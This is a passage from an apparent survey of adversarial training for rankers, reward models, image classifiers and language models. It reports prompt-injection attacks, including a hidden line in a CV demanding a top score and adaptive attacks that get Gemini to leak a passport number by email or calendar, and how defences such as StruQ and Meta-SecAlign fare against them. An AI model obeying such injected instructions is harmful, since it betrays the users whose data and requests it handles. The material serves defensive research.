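L = λ × ranking loss on clean data + (1 − λ) × penalty for changes to the list

The first term rewards the model for scoring relevant passages above irrelevant ones. The second compares the model's rankings of the same list before and after the simulated attack changes some passages, and penalises the model more the further the two rankings diverge. Liu and colleagues weighted both terms equally in the main experiment and altered only passages that weren't marked as relevant, which reduces the risk of training on a wrong label.

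Liu and colleagues tried three penalties. The simplest compares how the total score is divided among the passages before and after the attack. They point out that this penalty may be too mild for an attack that has fully succeeded, because when one passage jumps from last to first and all the others slip one place, most of the list looks almost the same.

The other two penalties, ListNet and ListMLE, come from earlier methods for training rankers on whole lists. Both convert scores into probabilities for entire orders. Suppose the scores of passages A, B and C convert to weights of 6, 3 and 1. The chance of drawing A first is 6/10, and the chance of then drawing B is 3/4, so the order A, B, C has a probability of 0.45. If an attack raises C's weight to 9, the probability falls to 6/18 × 3/12, or about 0.08. The ListMLE penalty is the negative logarithm of this probability, which rises from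 0.80 to 2.48. ListNet compares the probabilities of orders under the two sets of scores, which takes more computation.

### What PIAT cost on MS MARCO

Liu and colleagues tested PIAT on MS MARCO, a collection of about 8.8 million web passages. BM25, the word-matching formula, fetched 100 candidates for each query, and the trained model reordered them. For 1,000 test queries, the team attacked nine passages each, one from every block of ten places between 11th and 100th. The attacks again replaced words with synonyms, up to 20 per passage in training. For the BERT ranker, the results were:

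| Training or defence | Clean MRR@10 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3831 | 92.1% |
| Random synonyms added | 0.3705 | 63.2% |
| Adversarial examples added | 0.3743 | 55.1% |
| PIAT with ListNet | 0.3892 | 36.1% |
| PIAT with ListMLE | 0.3910 | 38.3% |
| CertDR | 0.3202 | 56.9% (measured differently) |

Plain adversarial training lowered clean MRR@10 by about 2%, less than random synonyms did. PIAT did not lower it, and its small gain was statistically significant with ListMLE but not with ListNet. CertDR, the certified defence that averages over random copies of a document, lowered it by 16%. CertDR's attack success rate is conditional, as defined by Wu and colleagues, so it can't be compared directly with the others.

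The results for two other rankers were similar. Plain adversarial training lowered the clean MRR@10 of PROP, another pretrained language model, by about 2%, and that of ConvKNRM, an older and weaker model, by about 6%. PIAT slightly raised the clean scores of both.

Liu and colleagues attribute the defence's improved ranking of unaltered passages to the unlabelled passages that the penalty lets the model learn from. That is plausible, but they didn't test the same penalty with random synonyms, which would show whether the gain needs adversarial examples. The trade-off also reappears within PIAT when λ changes. Values that put too much weight on the penalty noticeably reduced clean accuracy and added little robustness, while values that put too little weight on it made the model much easier to attack.

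The low attack success rates call for more caution than the clean scores. Liu and colleagues trained and tested on the same type of attack, and they don't say whether they generated new test attacks against each defended ranker or reused those made for the undefended one. They mention reuse only for BM25, which they tested on examples designed to fool BERT. This suggests that they attacked the other rankers directly.

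The reused examples still raised the passage in 56% of cases on BM25, which works nothing like BERT. Any rise counted as a success, so an attack that no longer fits its target can still succeed about half the time. If the team also reused attacks on the defended models, the 55% for plain adversarial training might show only that the old examples no longer fit those models.

### Why studies disagree about the cost

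Adversarial training reduced accuracy on unmanipulated data by 2% for a text ranker and by half for an image search model. Both results are credible, but the studies differ in the changes they permit, how intensively they train, the models they use and what they measure.

Image classifiers offer the largest comparison. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, took all 186 models from four tracks of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, and compared their clean accuracy with that of ordinary classifiers. Papers on robust models rarely make this comparison. The differences below are averages in percentage points:

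| Images and permitted change | Against the best ordinary classifier | Against the same or a similar design | Against the same design only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

On CIFAR-10, training against the weaker attack, which limits the total change to a picture, reduced accuracy by about half as much as training against the stronger one. The number of categories also matters. Under the same pixel limit, the loss was about twice as large on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, as on CIFAR-10, which has ten.

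The measured loss in accuracy depends as much on which models are compared as on the attack. The last column shows the loss for a developer who has already chosen a design, and the first shows it for one who could use any classifier. Even the last column is approximate, because Bunzel took the accuracies of the ordinarily trained models from published sources instead of training the models himself. For some ImageNet designs he used scores from an older training recipe when a better one existed, so the real loss there may be larger.

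The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness is also not fixed, since better training methods, larger networks and additional data have improved both, as one would expect if part of the loss in clean accuracy comes from limited data and model size. On CIFAR-10, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under attack. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison reached 93.6% and 75.3%, the second figure against a standard set of four attacks. The best ordinary classifier still had higher clean accuracy, at 99.5%. The newest robust model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the comparison may miss recent progress.

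The choice of measure can hide or exaggerate a loss in ranking accuracy. If a defence moved every correct item from first place to second, Recall@1 would fall from 1 to 0, but mean reciprocal rank would fall only to 0.5. The image search studies used Recall@1 and let the attacker change every pixel, whereas PIAT used mean reciprocal rank and limited the attacker to a small number of synonyms. Both differences make PIAT's loss of accuracy look smaller. Text may also be an easier setting, since Tamber and colleagues found no loss of clean accuracy when they trained text scoring models in 2026.

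### Scaling up dense retrievers

If limited data and small models cause part of the loss in accuracy, more data and larger models should reduce it. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues tested this on dense retrievers in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025). They trained BERT models of 0.5 million to just under 90 million parameters on 30,000 to 480,000 pairs of queries and relevant passages. For each model, they measured a loss based on how clearly the relevant passage outscored 256 random ones.

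With adversarial training, loss on unmanipulated data and loss under synonym attacks both fell smoothly as the models and datasets grew. Without it, performance under attack varied too erratically to fit a curve. At any given size, adversarial training produced the most robust retrievers, but they performed poorly on unmanipulated data.

Liu and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on data and accuracy on unmanipulated data more on model size, so improving both takes much more data and a much larger model. They estimate that a 10% gain in both over the best retriever of the time, which had 7 billion parameters, would take 175 billion parameters and ten times the training data. This estimate is little more than a guess, because it extrapolates from models about 2,000 times smaller.

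The conclusion also looks doubtful for manipulated text. It relies heavily on tests with unfamiliar topics, which Liu and colleagues count as another form of robustness. In their fitted curves for adversarially trained models, increasing model size helps robustness more than clean performance, while adding data helps both about equally. Doubling the model size cuts the reducible part of the loss to 45% of its former value under attack and to 55% on clean data. Doubling the data cuts it to 57% and 55%, respectively.

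A better balance in training may achieve more than scale. Liu and colleagues adjust the weight ω of the robustness loss after every step, so that neither goal dominates:

new ω = ω − 0.1 × (clean loss / robustness loss − 1/ω₀)

The weight ω stays between 0 and 1. Its starting value, ω₀, comes from earlier runs that searched for the point where neither accuracy on clean data nor robustness could improve without harming the other. If the clean loss becomes too large relative to the robustness loss, ω falls and training shifts towards clean data. In experiments, adjusting ω this way came close to the best balance found.

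They also estimate that the method makes scaling up to 2.5 times as efficient on a budget of $5,000. This estimate is also an extrapolation, because at their assumed price of 60 cents per training example, the budget buys at most about 8,300 examples, far fewer than the smallest dataset they trained on.

### Computing time

Adversarial training also takes more computing time, because developers have to search for harmful changes as well as update the model. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* reported in 2019 that it was typically more than ten times slower, and cited newer methods that avoided most of the slowdown. For text rankers, Liu and colleagues list the time needed to generate adversarial examples as a limitation of PIAT, although they generated them for only some of the training data.

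Adversarial training requires extra computation only during training, so the finished ranker handles a query as fast as an undefended one of the same design. Defences that average over randomly altered copies of a document, such as RobustMask, instead add computation at query time, because the search engine has to score many copies of each document for every query.

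## Protection against kinds of attack left out of training

Developers can only generate training examples of attacks they know about, and sellers will keep looking for others. So adversarial training is much more useful if it also protects against kinds of attack left out of training, an effect researchers call robustness transfer.

Training against one attack seems likely to give some protection against others. Two attacks may exploit the same weakness, such as a tendency to respond to single words, in which case training against either weakens both. But the scorer with one trainable weight learned to resist changes to the seller's text and remained just as vulnerable to changes in a third feature. Only experiments can show which case a real ranking model resembles. Tamber and colleagues describe their experiments as the first to test whether protection carries over to attacks left out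 of training in text scoring models.

### Five kinds of training for three kinds of model

The team trained a dense retriever with about 110 million parameters, a reranker with 0.6 billion and a reward model with 3 billion. The retriever processes query and passage separately, while the reranker reads the two together. They attacked each model in up to five ways:

- simple edits, which insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words;
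- gradient-guided swaps, which use the model's own gradients to choose replacement tokens (words or parts of words);
- fluent swaps, which take their replacements from a second language model that fills in missing words;
- sentence injection, which adds an unrelated sentence;
- query injection, which adds the query itself and applies only to the retriever and the reranker.

For the edits and swaps, a search keeps the 16 best versions of a text, tries 16 variants of each, and repeats this for up to 512 steps. It succeeds if an irrelevant passage reaches first place, or if an answer that people rejected outscores the one they preferred. Query injection also has to bring an irrelevant passage to first place. Sentence injection has a much easier goal, because the team adds the sentence to a relevant passage or a preferred answer and counts any rise in score as a success. Comparing a 20% success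 rate for sentence injection with a 90% rate for swaps therefore doesn't show which attack is more dangerous.

Three of the five training methods use altered copies of the training texts, made with simple edits, gradient-guided swaps or injected text. The model minimises the clean loss plus the squared penalty for altered texts that outscore their originals:

clean loss + w × average of max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²

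where s(x) is the score of the original text, s(x′) the score of the altered copy and w the weight of the penalty. For query injection, s(x) is the relevant passage's score. The fourth method is PGD on the token embeddings, and the fifth trains the model to give paraphrases similar scores.

A combined method uses everything the other methods use in training except the paraphrases. To save computation, it applies only one of the three alterations, chosen at random, to each text, but it applies PGD to every text. No method trains on fluent swaps, so they are an unseen attack for every model.

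### What carried over in rerankers

The table gives the share of attacks on the reranker that succeeded, with the average number of steps in brackets. Effectiveness is the mean nDCG@10 on unaltered data from 12 test collections, multiplied by 100.

| Training | Sentence injection | Query injection | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Fluent swaps | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
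| Ordinary | 21.1% | 3.08% | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (61.8) | 93.8% (87.6) | 61.5 |
| Simple edits | 23.0% | 3.05% | 75.6% (270) | 95.2% (106) | 90.7% (115) | 62.1 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 21.8% | 2.96% | 85.2% (202) | 88.3% (178) | 91.4% (111) | 61.5 |
| PGD | 20.1% | 3.29% | 91.1% (168) | 97.6% (76.2) | 94.9% (90.9) | 62.2 |
| Injected text | 0.20% | 0.03% | 96.2% (112) | 100% (52.4) | 95.9% (82.5) | 61.9 |
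| Paraphrases | 21.1% | 2.57% | 95.9% (114) | 98.3% (55.4) | 94.5% (87.5) | 62.3 |
| Combined | 0.32% | 0.03% | 80.8% (273) | 94.5% (151) | 92.4% (116) | 62.4 |

Training on injected text cut the success rate of sentence injection from 21.1% to 0.20%, but training on token swaps did not lower it. The two attacks apparently exploit different weaknesses. Part of the drop comes from a close match between training and test, because the training penalty applies to exactly the outcome that is counted as a success in the test, although the test sentences differed from the training sentences.

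Protection carried over between different ways of editing the existing words. Training a reranker on simple edits, which need no gradients, raised the number of steps gradient-guided attacks needed from 62 to 106. Training on gradient-guided swaps raised the number for simple edits from 122 to 202. PGD also helped, but less, although it is the standard method for images.

Injection training gave no protection against gradient-guided token swaps. Successful attacks took about 52 steps on both the ordinary reranker and the injection-trained one. The average over all attacks fell from 61.8 steps to 52.4 with injection training because it counts each failed attack as 512 steps. About 2% of attacks on the ordinary reranker failed, which adds 11 steps to its average, and none failed on the injection-trained one.

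The gain from combined training remains after the same correction. Gradient-guided attacks on the combined model still succeeded 94.5% of the time, but successful attacks took about 130 steps, compared with 52 for the ordinary reranker. The combined model also performed nearly as well as models trained on a single kind of attack, with 0.32% on sentence injection compared with 0.20% for injection training alone.

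The combined model had trained on four of the five attacks in the table, so its good results on those four aren't evidence of transfer. Its only real transfer test is the fifth attack, fluent swaps. That attack's success rate fell from 93.8% to 92.4%, while the effort it took rose by about a third. Fluent swaps may be the most important attack for a shop, because they leave the most readable text and don't need access to the model's parameters.

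Some of the rises from fluent swaps may be justified, however. In one example, a passage about trees reached first place for a question about caffeine after 113 swaps, and by then it mentioned coffee cravings. It still didn't answer the question, but it was closer to the topic. Tamber and colleagues similarly point out that many single swaps may fit the context well enough for a small rise in score to be harmless.

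### Stronger training and clean accuracy

Stronger adversarial training mostly improves the protection a model already has. When the training weight on simple edits was raised from 2 to 64, their success rate against the reranker fell from 75.6% to 30.2%, and gradient-guided attacks needed 168 steps instead of 106. But sentence injection still succeeded in 23.4% of cases, and query injection's success rate rose from 3.05% to 3.80%.

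The reranker's average effectiveness rose from 61.5 to 62.4 with combined training, and results improved on 10 of the 12 collections. The two largest gains, of almost three points each, were on collections of climate claims and of arguments. Effectiveness fell by 1.2 points on a collection about COVID-19.

The lack of a drop in clean accuracy is partly a result of how the team chose the settings. The medium strength in the table is the one with the lowest loss on unaltered development data, and the weak and strong settings were also meant to beat ordinary training on that measure. A setting that sacrificed clean accuracy for much more robustness would not have qualified. The result shows that some useful settings don't reduce clean accuracy, but not how much more robustness developers could get by accepting a reduction.

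### Retrievers and reward models

How well protection carries over also depends on the kind of model:

| Model and training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Fluent swaps | Sentence injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, ordinary | 99.7% (63) | 100% (16) | 100% (34) | 31.2% |
| Retriever, combined | 93.5% (163) | 100% (24) | 100% (44) | 10.4% |
| Reward model, ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
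| Reward model, injected text | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Reward model, combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Gradient-guided swaps always succeeded against the retriever, regardless of which medium-strength training it had received. Combined training only increased the number of steps needed from 16 to 24. Even injection training, which was very effective for the reranker, left 10.2% of injected sentences with a higher score. One possible reason is that the retriever converts a passage to numbers before receiving the query, so it can't check which parts of the passage are relevant. The retriever's effectiveness rose slightly, from 57.0 to 57.7.

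Protection transferred most in the reward model, which Tamber and colleagues also used to train language models. Injection training cut the success of simple edits from 93.3% to 85.0% and made successful attacks take longer. It also protected against simple edits and fluent swaps better than PGD did. Training on gradient-guided swaps reduced the success of simple edits to 73.7%. Tamber and colleagues don't explain why protection from injection training carries over in this model but not in the reranker, so it may not do so in other reward models. Fluent swaps still succeeded 97% of the time against the combined model, whose accuracy on unaltered preference data was 62.9%, compared with 63.3% for the ordinary model.

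Larger models don't solve the problem by themselves. The team also attacked three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of strong reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs. As far as the team knows, these models had no adversarial training. Gradient-guided swaps succeeded 86% of the time on the smallest model (1 billion parameters), 68% on the middle one (3 billion) and 88% on the largest (8 billion). Sentence injection worked better as the models grew, but its success rate never exceeded about 2%.

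Tamber and colleagues conclude that current adversarial training for language models is often short-sighted because it generalises poorly across attacks. Their results support this well for generalisation between edits and injections. Across different kinds of edits, the results are more encouraging than the success rates alone suggest.

### How a small test budget flatters a defence

Tamber and colleagues repeated one test with a smaller search, which kept eight versions of a text, tried eight variants of each and stopped after 128 steps. That allows about 8,000 candidates per attack instead of 131,000. The attack used simple edits against two retrievers, one with ordinary training and one with strong training on simple edits:

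| Training | Success with the small search | Success with the large search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.16% | 99.66% |
| Simple edits, strong | 9.28% | 78.01% |

A developer who ran only the small search would report that training stopped seven out of eight attacks, but with the large search, training stopped about one in five.

The defence slows attacks more than it stops them. In the large search, attacks took an average of 63 steps against the ordinary retriever and 263 against the trained one. A limit of 128 steps falls between these averages, so many attacks on the ordinary retriever finish within it and most of those on the trained one don't. With a high enough limit, both success rates might approach 100%. They would then no longer show the benefit, even though attacks on the trained retriever would still take about four times as many steps.

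Reports of a success rate therefore need to include the search budget, and preferably the effort each attack took. Average effort isn't enough by itself either. If it counts failed attacks at the maximum number of steps, as it did for the reranker trained on injected text, it mixes the failure rate with the effort of successful attacks, and a higher maximum would change the result. An average over successful attacks alone would leave out the attacks that the defence stopped. Plotting the success rate against the number of steps would avoid these problems.

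Tests on other language models support the same conclusion. Howe and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found that attack success rates rose smoothly as attackers used more computation, including against adversarially trained models. In all the models they studied, increasing the attacker's computation outpaced adversarial training, though they think larger models might eventually give the defender the advantage.

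Forcing an attacker to make more edits can still help a shop. Simple edits took 407 steps to bring the passage about trees to first place, and by then much of its second half was gibberish that a spelling check would catch. Fluent swaps leave readable text, so forcing the attacker to make more of them helps less.

### Image classifiers trained on several kinds of change

Researchers studying image classifiers had encountered the same problem years earlier. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that protection against one kind of change can rule out protection against another. They used the task from Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and many weak ones.

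In the earlier example with 10,000 weak features, an attacker who shifts every feature by 0.08 reverses the average of the weak features but can't flip the strong one, whose value is 1 or −1. A second attacker can distribute a total change of 2 over all the features, which is enough to flip the strong feature but moves the average of the weak ones by at most 0.0002. A classifier can therefore resist the first attacker by relying on the strong feature, or the second by relying on the weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier resists both, because any classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%.

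A text ranker may face a milder form of this conflict. A pasted query can mislead a ranker that relies on the single best-matching sentence, while many small edits can mislead one that averages over the whole text. The combined reranker lost so little protection against either attack that the conflict can't have been severe in that case.

In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments on CIFAR-10, the conflict was also partial. They limited the change either per pixel or in total, and trained on whichever altered version of each image did more harm. The last column gives the share of images that the classifier got right under both attacks:

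| Training | Accuracy, limit per pixel | Accuracy under both |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per pixel | 71.0% | 16.4% |
| Limit on the total | 53.4% | 53.1% |
| Both | not compared here | 61.1% |

A classifier trained only on attacks with the per-pixel limit would look quite robust when tested with that kind of attack, but an attacker who could use either kind would defeat it on most images. Training on both closed most of the gap. If there were no conflict between the two, a single model could have reached 66.2%.

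*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, a 2019 paper on the same problem, warns that these accuracies might fall if the attacks restarted from several random points. But Tramèr and Boneh's paper lists 20 restarts for CIFAR-10, so this objection may not apply to the figures above.

Their results on handwritten digits held up less well under better testing. A network trained on three kinds of pixel change seemed to resist all of them, but attacks that don't use gradients reduced its accuracy to about 50%. The network had learned to ignore faint pixels, which is a good defence against small changes to every pixel. But this also makes the gradient for a dark pixel zero, so a gradient search can miss a large change to that pixel that would fool the network. The original test missed this weakness because it relied on gradients, and a larger budget for the same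 search might not have helped.

Attackers can also mix two kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on per-pixel changes and on small rotations and shifts. Its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one kind of change for each image, but 56.0% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both. On digits, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Tamber and colleagues tested each attack separately, so their combined models might do worse against a seller who both pastes in a sentence and swaps a few words.

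### Tests on unforeseen attacks

A stricter test uses attacks left out of training. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 classifiers on photographs in 100 categories and tested them with targeted attacks. They treated six of their eight attacks as unforeseen, including simulated fog, snow and changes to the image's compression. A score of 100 means a classifier does as well against an attack as the best models trained on that attack.

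Ordinary classifiers scored an average of 14 against the six unforeseen attacks. Training on changes of up to 4 brightness levels per pixel raised the average to 42, so protection carried over to attacks left out of training. Raising the limit to 32 levels improved the score against per-pixel changes from 72 to 88 but lowered the average against unforeseen attacks to 32, because the classifiers had specialised in the attack used in training. Training with a limit on the straight-line distance between the original and altered images gave the highest average, 51, which is about half of what training directly on the unforeseen attacks could achieve.

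Kang and colleagues also found an effect like that of the small search budget. A classifier trained on one attack seemed to resist another that bends the image when the bending was slight, but this resistance disappeared when the bending was stronger.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared starting models by fine-tuning 40 pretrained image models on per-pixel changes, then testing them against other limits on pixel changes and ordinary disturbances such as blur and snow. It covered 1,440 combinations of model, training method and dataset. Convolutional networks, an older design that processes an image in small patches, often did best when pretrained on large labelled datasets. TRADES did better overall than plain adversarial training. When computation was limited, models that had already received adversarial training were the best starting point. All the models had fewer than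 100 million parameters and the datasets were small, so the ranking of designs may not hold for larger systems.

Training against one kind of change can still conflict with training against another. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) trained transformers, the design behind most language models, on three kinds of pixel change at once. The models were less accurate under attack than when trained on a single kind, but their accuracy improved with more training examples.

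Papers also differ in how they define robustness scores. *Generalist++* (2025) defines "union robustness" as the average of a model's accuracies under two attacks, whereas Tramèr and Boneh count only the images classified correctly under both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh's classifier trained against attacks with a per-pixel limit scores 44.9% by the first definition and 16.4% by the second. The second figure is the relevant one for security because an attacker can choose whichever method works.

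The list of attacks on text rankers to hold out of training keeps growing. *Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, 2026) groups existing attacks by whether they change single words, insert short trigger phrases, add whole sentences or rewrite the document. It also introduces an attack that trains a language model to write sentences connecting a document to the query, and this attack promoted documents across several types of ranker. Tamber and colleagues trained on unrelated sentences and pasted queries, which resemble these connecting sentences only in that they add text. A developer would have to test whether injection training also protects against the connecting sentences.

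## Attackers who adapt to the defence

An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and designs the attack to beat it. Sellers in a real shop can do this because they can see where their listing ranks and try another edit when one stops working. Testing on attacks left out of training doesn't cover this case, since those attacks were designed without the defence in mind.

Developers usually test a model on data that resemble what it will process in use, but such tests are unreliable when attackers choose the data. Suppose 100 sellers each add a different sentence to a listing, and 98 of the sentences have no effect on a retrained ranker. The attack success rate is 2%. If the two successful sellers share their sentences and all 100 use them the next month, the rate rises to 100% although the ranker hasn't changed. Microsoft found free tools for building hidden prompts, so this kind of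 sharing already happens.

Security engineers judge a defence by the strongest attack against it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) traces this principle to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. The paper assumes that the attacker knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power. The developer must choose a defence before release, and the attacker can study it afterwards. Without a certificate, a test can't prove that a defence is secure, but can at best show that people tried hard to break it and failed.

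### Precomputed and weak examples in image classifiers

Research on image classifiers had already shown that adversarial training fails against adaptive attackers if it takes the shortcut of computing adversarial examples in advance or of searching for them with a single gradient step. Attacks that took many small steps fooled the networks that Kurakin and colleagues had trained with the single-step method.

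For these failures, Nasr and colleagues cite Tramèr and co-authors (2018) and Wong and co-authors (2020). They make an exception for training that optimises the changes inside the training loop, as Mądry and colleagues did. They also cite a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner on circumventing defences as evidence that this method survived attack. It protects only against the kinds of change used in the loop, and even then incompletely.

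In-loop training needs a thorough search at every update, which is expensive for language models. Their developers began with fixed sets.

### Training a language model to ignore injected instructions

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) introduces prompt injection with the example of an employer who asks a language model to rate each CV from 1 to 10. One applicant hides a line in their CV telling the model to answer 10. This is also an attack on a ranking, since the employer will sort the applicants by their ratings.

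StruQ has two parts. A program in front of the model puts the employer's instruction and the applicant's text into separate fields. It marks the fields with reserved symbols and deletes those symbols from the applicant's text, so that the applicant can't forge a new instruction field. The model then has to learn to obey only one field, and its training data come from an ordinary collection of instructions and answers:

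1. Leave half of the examples unchanged.
2. In a quarter, add the instruction from another example to the outside text.
3. In the last quarter, put a made-up answer before the added instruction, as if the model had already finished the first task.
4. Keep the correct answer to the original instruction in every case.

Examples without any outside text also stay unchanged. Copying the label is safer here than in training on synonyms, because a stray instruction in a CV doesn't change what the employer asked for. In the terms used for rankers, this is fixed-set training, and it takes little compute because it combines existing examples without any search.

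Chen and colleagues tested two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama and Mistral. Training reduced the success rate of hand-written attacks from as high as 96% to at most 2%. Attacks that an algorithm optimised for each task succeeded much more often. The success rate of one that uses a language model to revise the injected text fell from 97% to 9% on Llama, but only from 100% to 36% on Mistral. A gradient-guided attack still succeeded more than half the time on both models. Chen and colleagues suggest that the injections used in training were too generic, since they were unrelated to the task, while the optimised ones were tailored to it.

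Ordinary performance hardly changed. A judge model preferred Llama's answers to a reference model's in 67.2% of cases before the training and 67.6% after. For Mistral, the share fell from 80.0% to 78.7%, a borderline significant loss. But poorly chosen training examples can do harm. In one variant, Chen and colleagues trained the model to reject requests with forged field markers. The most successful of six simple attacks then worked in 70% of cases, compared with 41% without a defence, and the model also began to reject honest requests.

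They also attacked their own system using near copies of the reserved symbols, which succeeded in at most 1% of cases. This test was adaptive, but it covered only the one family of attacks that the symbols were designed to stop.

### Meta-SecAlign

The same research group's next method, SecAlign, trains on pairs of answers. The model sees a text with an injected instruction and learns to prefer the answer to the user's request over the answer to the injection. SecAlign seemed to barely reduce performance on ordinary tasks until Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, applied it to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. On AgentDojo, a test in which a model uses tools such as email and calendars, the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%.

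One cause was that SecAlign always put the injected instruction at the end of the outside text, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo the last instruction was often the user's own request, and the model returned an empty answer. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the beginning. It also generates the preferred answers by giving the model itself the same request without the injection, so that training doesn't push it towards another model's style.

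With both changes, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model completed 84.5% of the AgentDojo tasks, more than the undefended model. Only this Llama model improved. The same training lowered the newer Qwen3.6-27B's score from 89.7% to 87.6%. The Llama model lost at most 2.7 points across eight tests of ordinary ability. It also became better at handling texts that contain harmless instructions, which matters for a shop with many product manuals. When asked to rephrase a command without carrying it out, it did so correctly in 78.9% of cases, up from 19.8%.

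Meta-SecAlign reduced the success rate of attacks fixed in advance from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo, and from 99.7% to 4.0% on SEP, which tests injected instructions in ordinary text tasks. A gradient-guided attack on the defended model still succeeded in 47.1% of cases, and Chen and colleagues say that prompt injection is not solved. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, reported that adaptive attacks raised the success rate against Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo from 2% to 96%.

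A success rate of 96% could still mean the defence offers some protection, if attacks would succeed even more often or take much less effort without it. A later comparison suggests that it offers little. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave an adaptive attacker up to 800 tries on each of 80 AgentDojo cases. The attacker succeeded in 81.3% of cases against an undefended Qwen3.6-27B and in 78.8% against the same model with Meta-SecAlign, a difference of two cases.

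### Training a Go program on its defeats

Prompt injection is a hard test for adversarial training because an instruction can be phrased in endless ways. The board game Go should be a much easier test. The rules limit every move, the best programs play far better than any human, and resisting an opponent's tricks is part of playing well, so robustness does not fundamentally conflict with ordinary skill.

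*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an opponent that reliably beats KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the ring. The opponent is otherwise so weak that amateurs beat it, and one of the researchers learned to use the trick without computer help. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues studied whether training could remove the weakness.

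KataGo's developer had already tried adversarial training. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and from December 2022 a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, started from hand-written positions in which it faced the original opponent's trick. That opponent never beat the retrained KataGo. Tseng and colleagues then trained it further against the new KataGo, and the opponent's win rate rose back to 92%. This took 8% as much computation as the defence, and the opponent's strategy changed only slightly. A second opponent learned a different kind of trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

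In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from new attacks to the program's training, but Tseng and colleagues again trained an opponent that beat the updated version. The new opponent won 56% of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move, far more than it needs to play at a superhuman level.

Their own defence came closer to in-loop training. For nine rounds, it alternated between training an opponent to beat the current KataGo and training KataGo to beat that opponent. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest opponent and the rest against itself. With a moderate amount of search, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the opponents from earlier rounds.

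Tseng and colleagues then trained a new opponent that had not taken part in the rounds of adversarial training. Training it took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended KataGo, and it won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. It won only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096, so adversarial training had made attacks harder when KataGo searched more. But the last opponent from the rounds, which had trained for longer, still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

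Nearly all of these opponents used some version of the ring. Human players find the versions similar and equally easy to stop, but KataGo learned to handle each one without learning the general rule. A text ranker might likewise learn to ignore one pasted sentence and still respond to a different one. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, and they think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might also protect against new ones. However, finding the attacks over the nine rounds took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

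### Repeated retraining at Google DeepMind

Companies that run a language model for millions of users can spread the rounds of attack and training over successive releases. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind continuously runs automated attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini and uses the results to improve the next version.

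For Gemini 2.5, the team wrote many different conversations in which the model uses tools and handles private data, then used automated attacks to produce thousands of injected texts that misled the model. To obtain correct answers, the team gave the model the same conversations with a warning about private data, and kept the answers that carried out the user's request and ignored the injection. The team trained Gemini on these answers and also gave it further adversarial training by reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour and doesn't require a reference answer.

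On 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The team then let the attacks adapt to the new model. The attacker wanted the model to send a user's passport number out through an email or a calendar entry, and only the email tool had appeared in training:

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
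|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (natural language) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic (natural language) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (random-looking text) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The success rate fell by an average of 47 percentage points, but most of that drop came from the random-looking text. An attacker can choose the method, so the relevant results are in the top row, where the training achieved almost nothing for the calendar. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the adaptive tests. They also think Gemini 2.5's greater ability partly offset the effect of the training, since models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to mislead.

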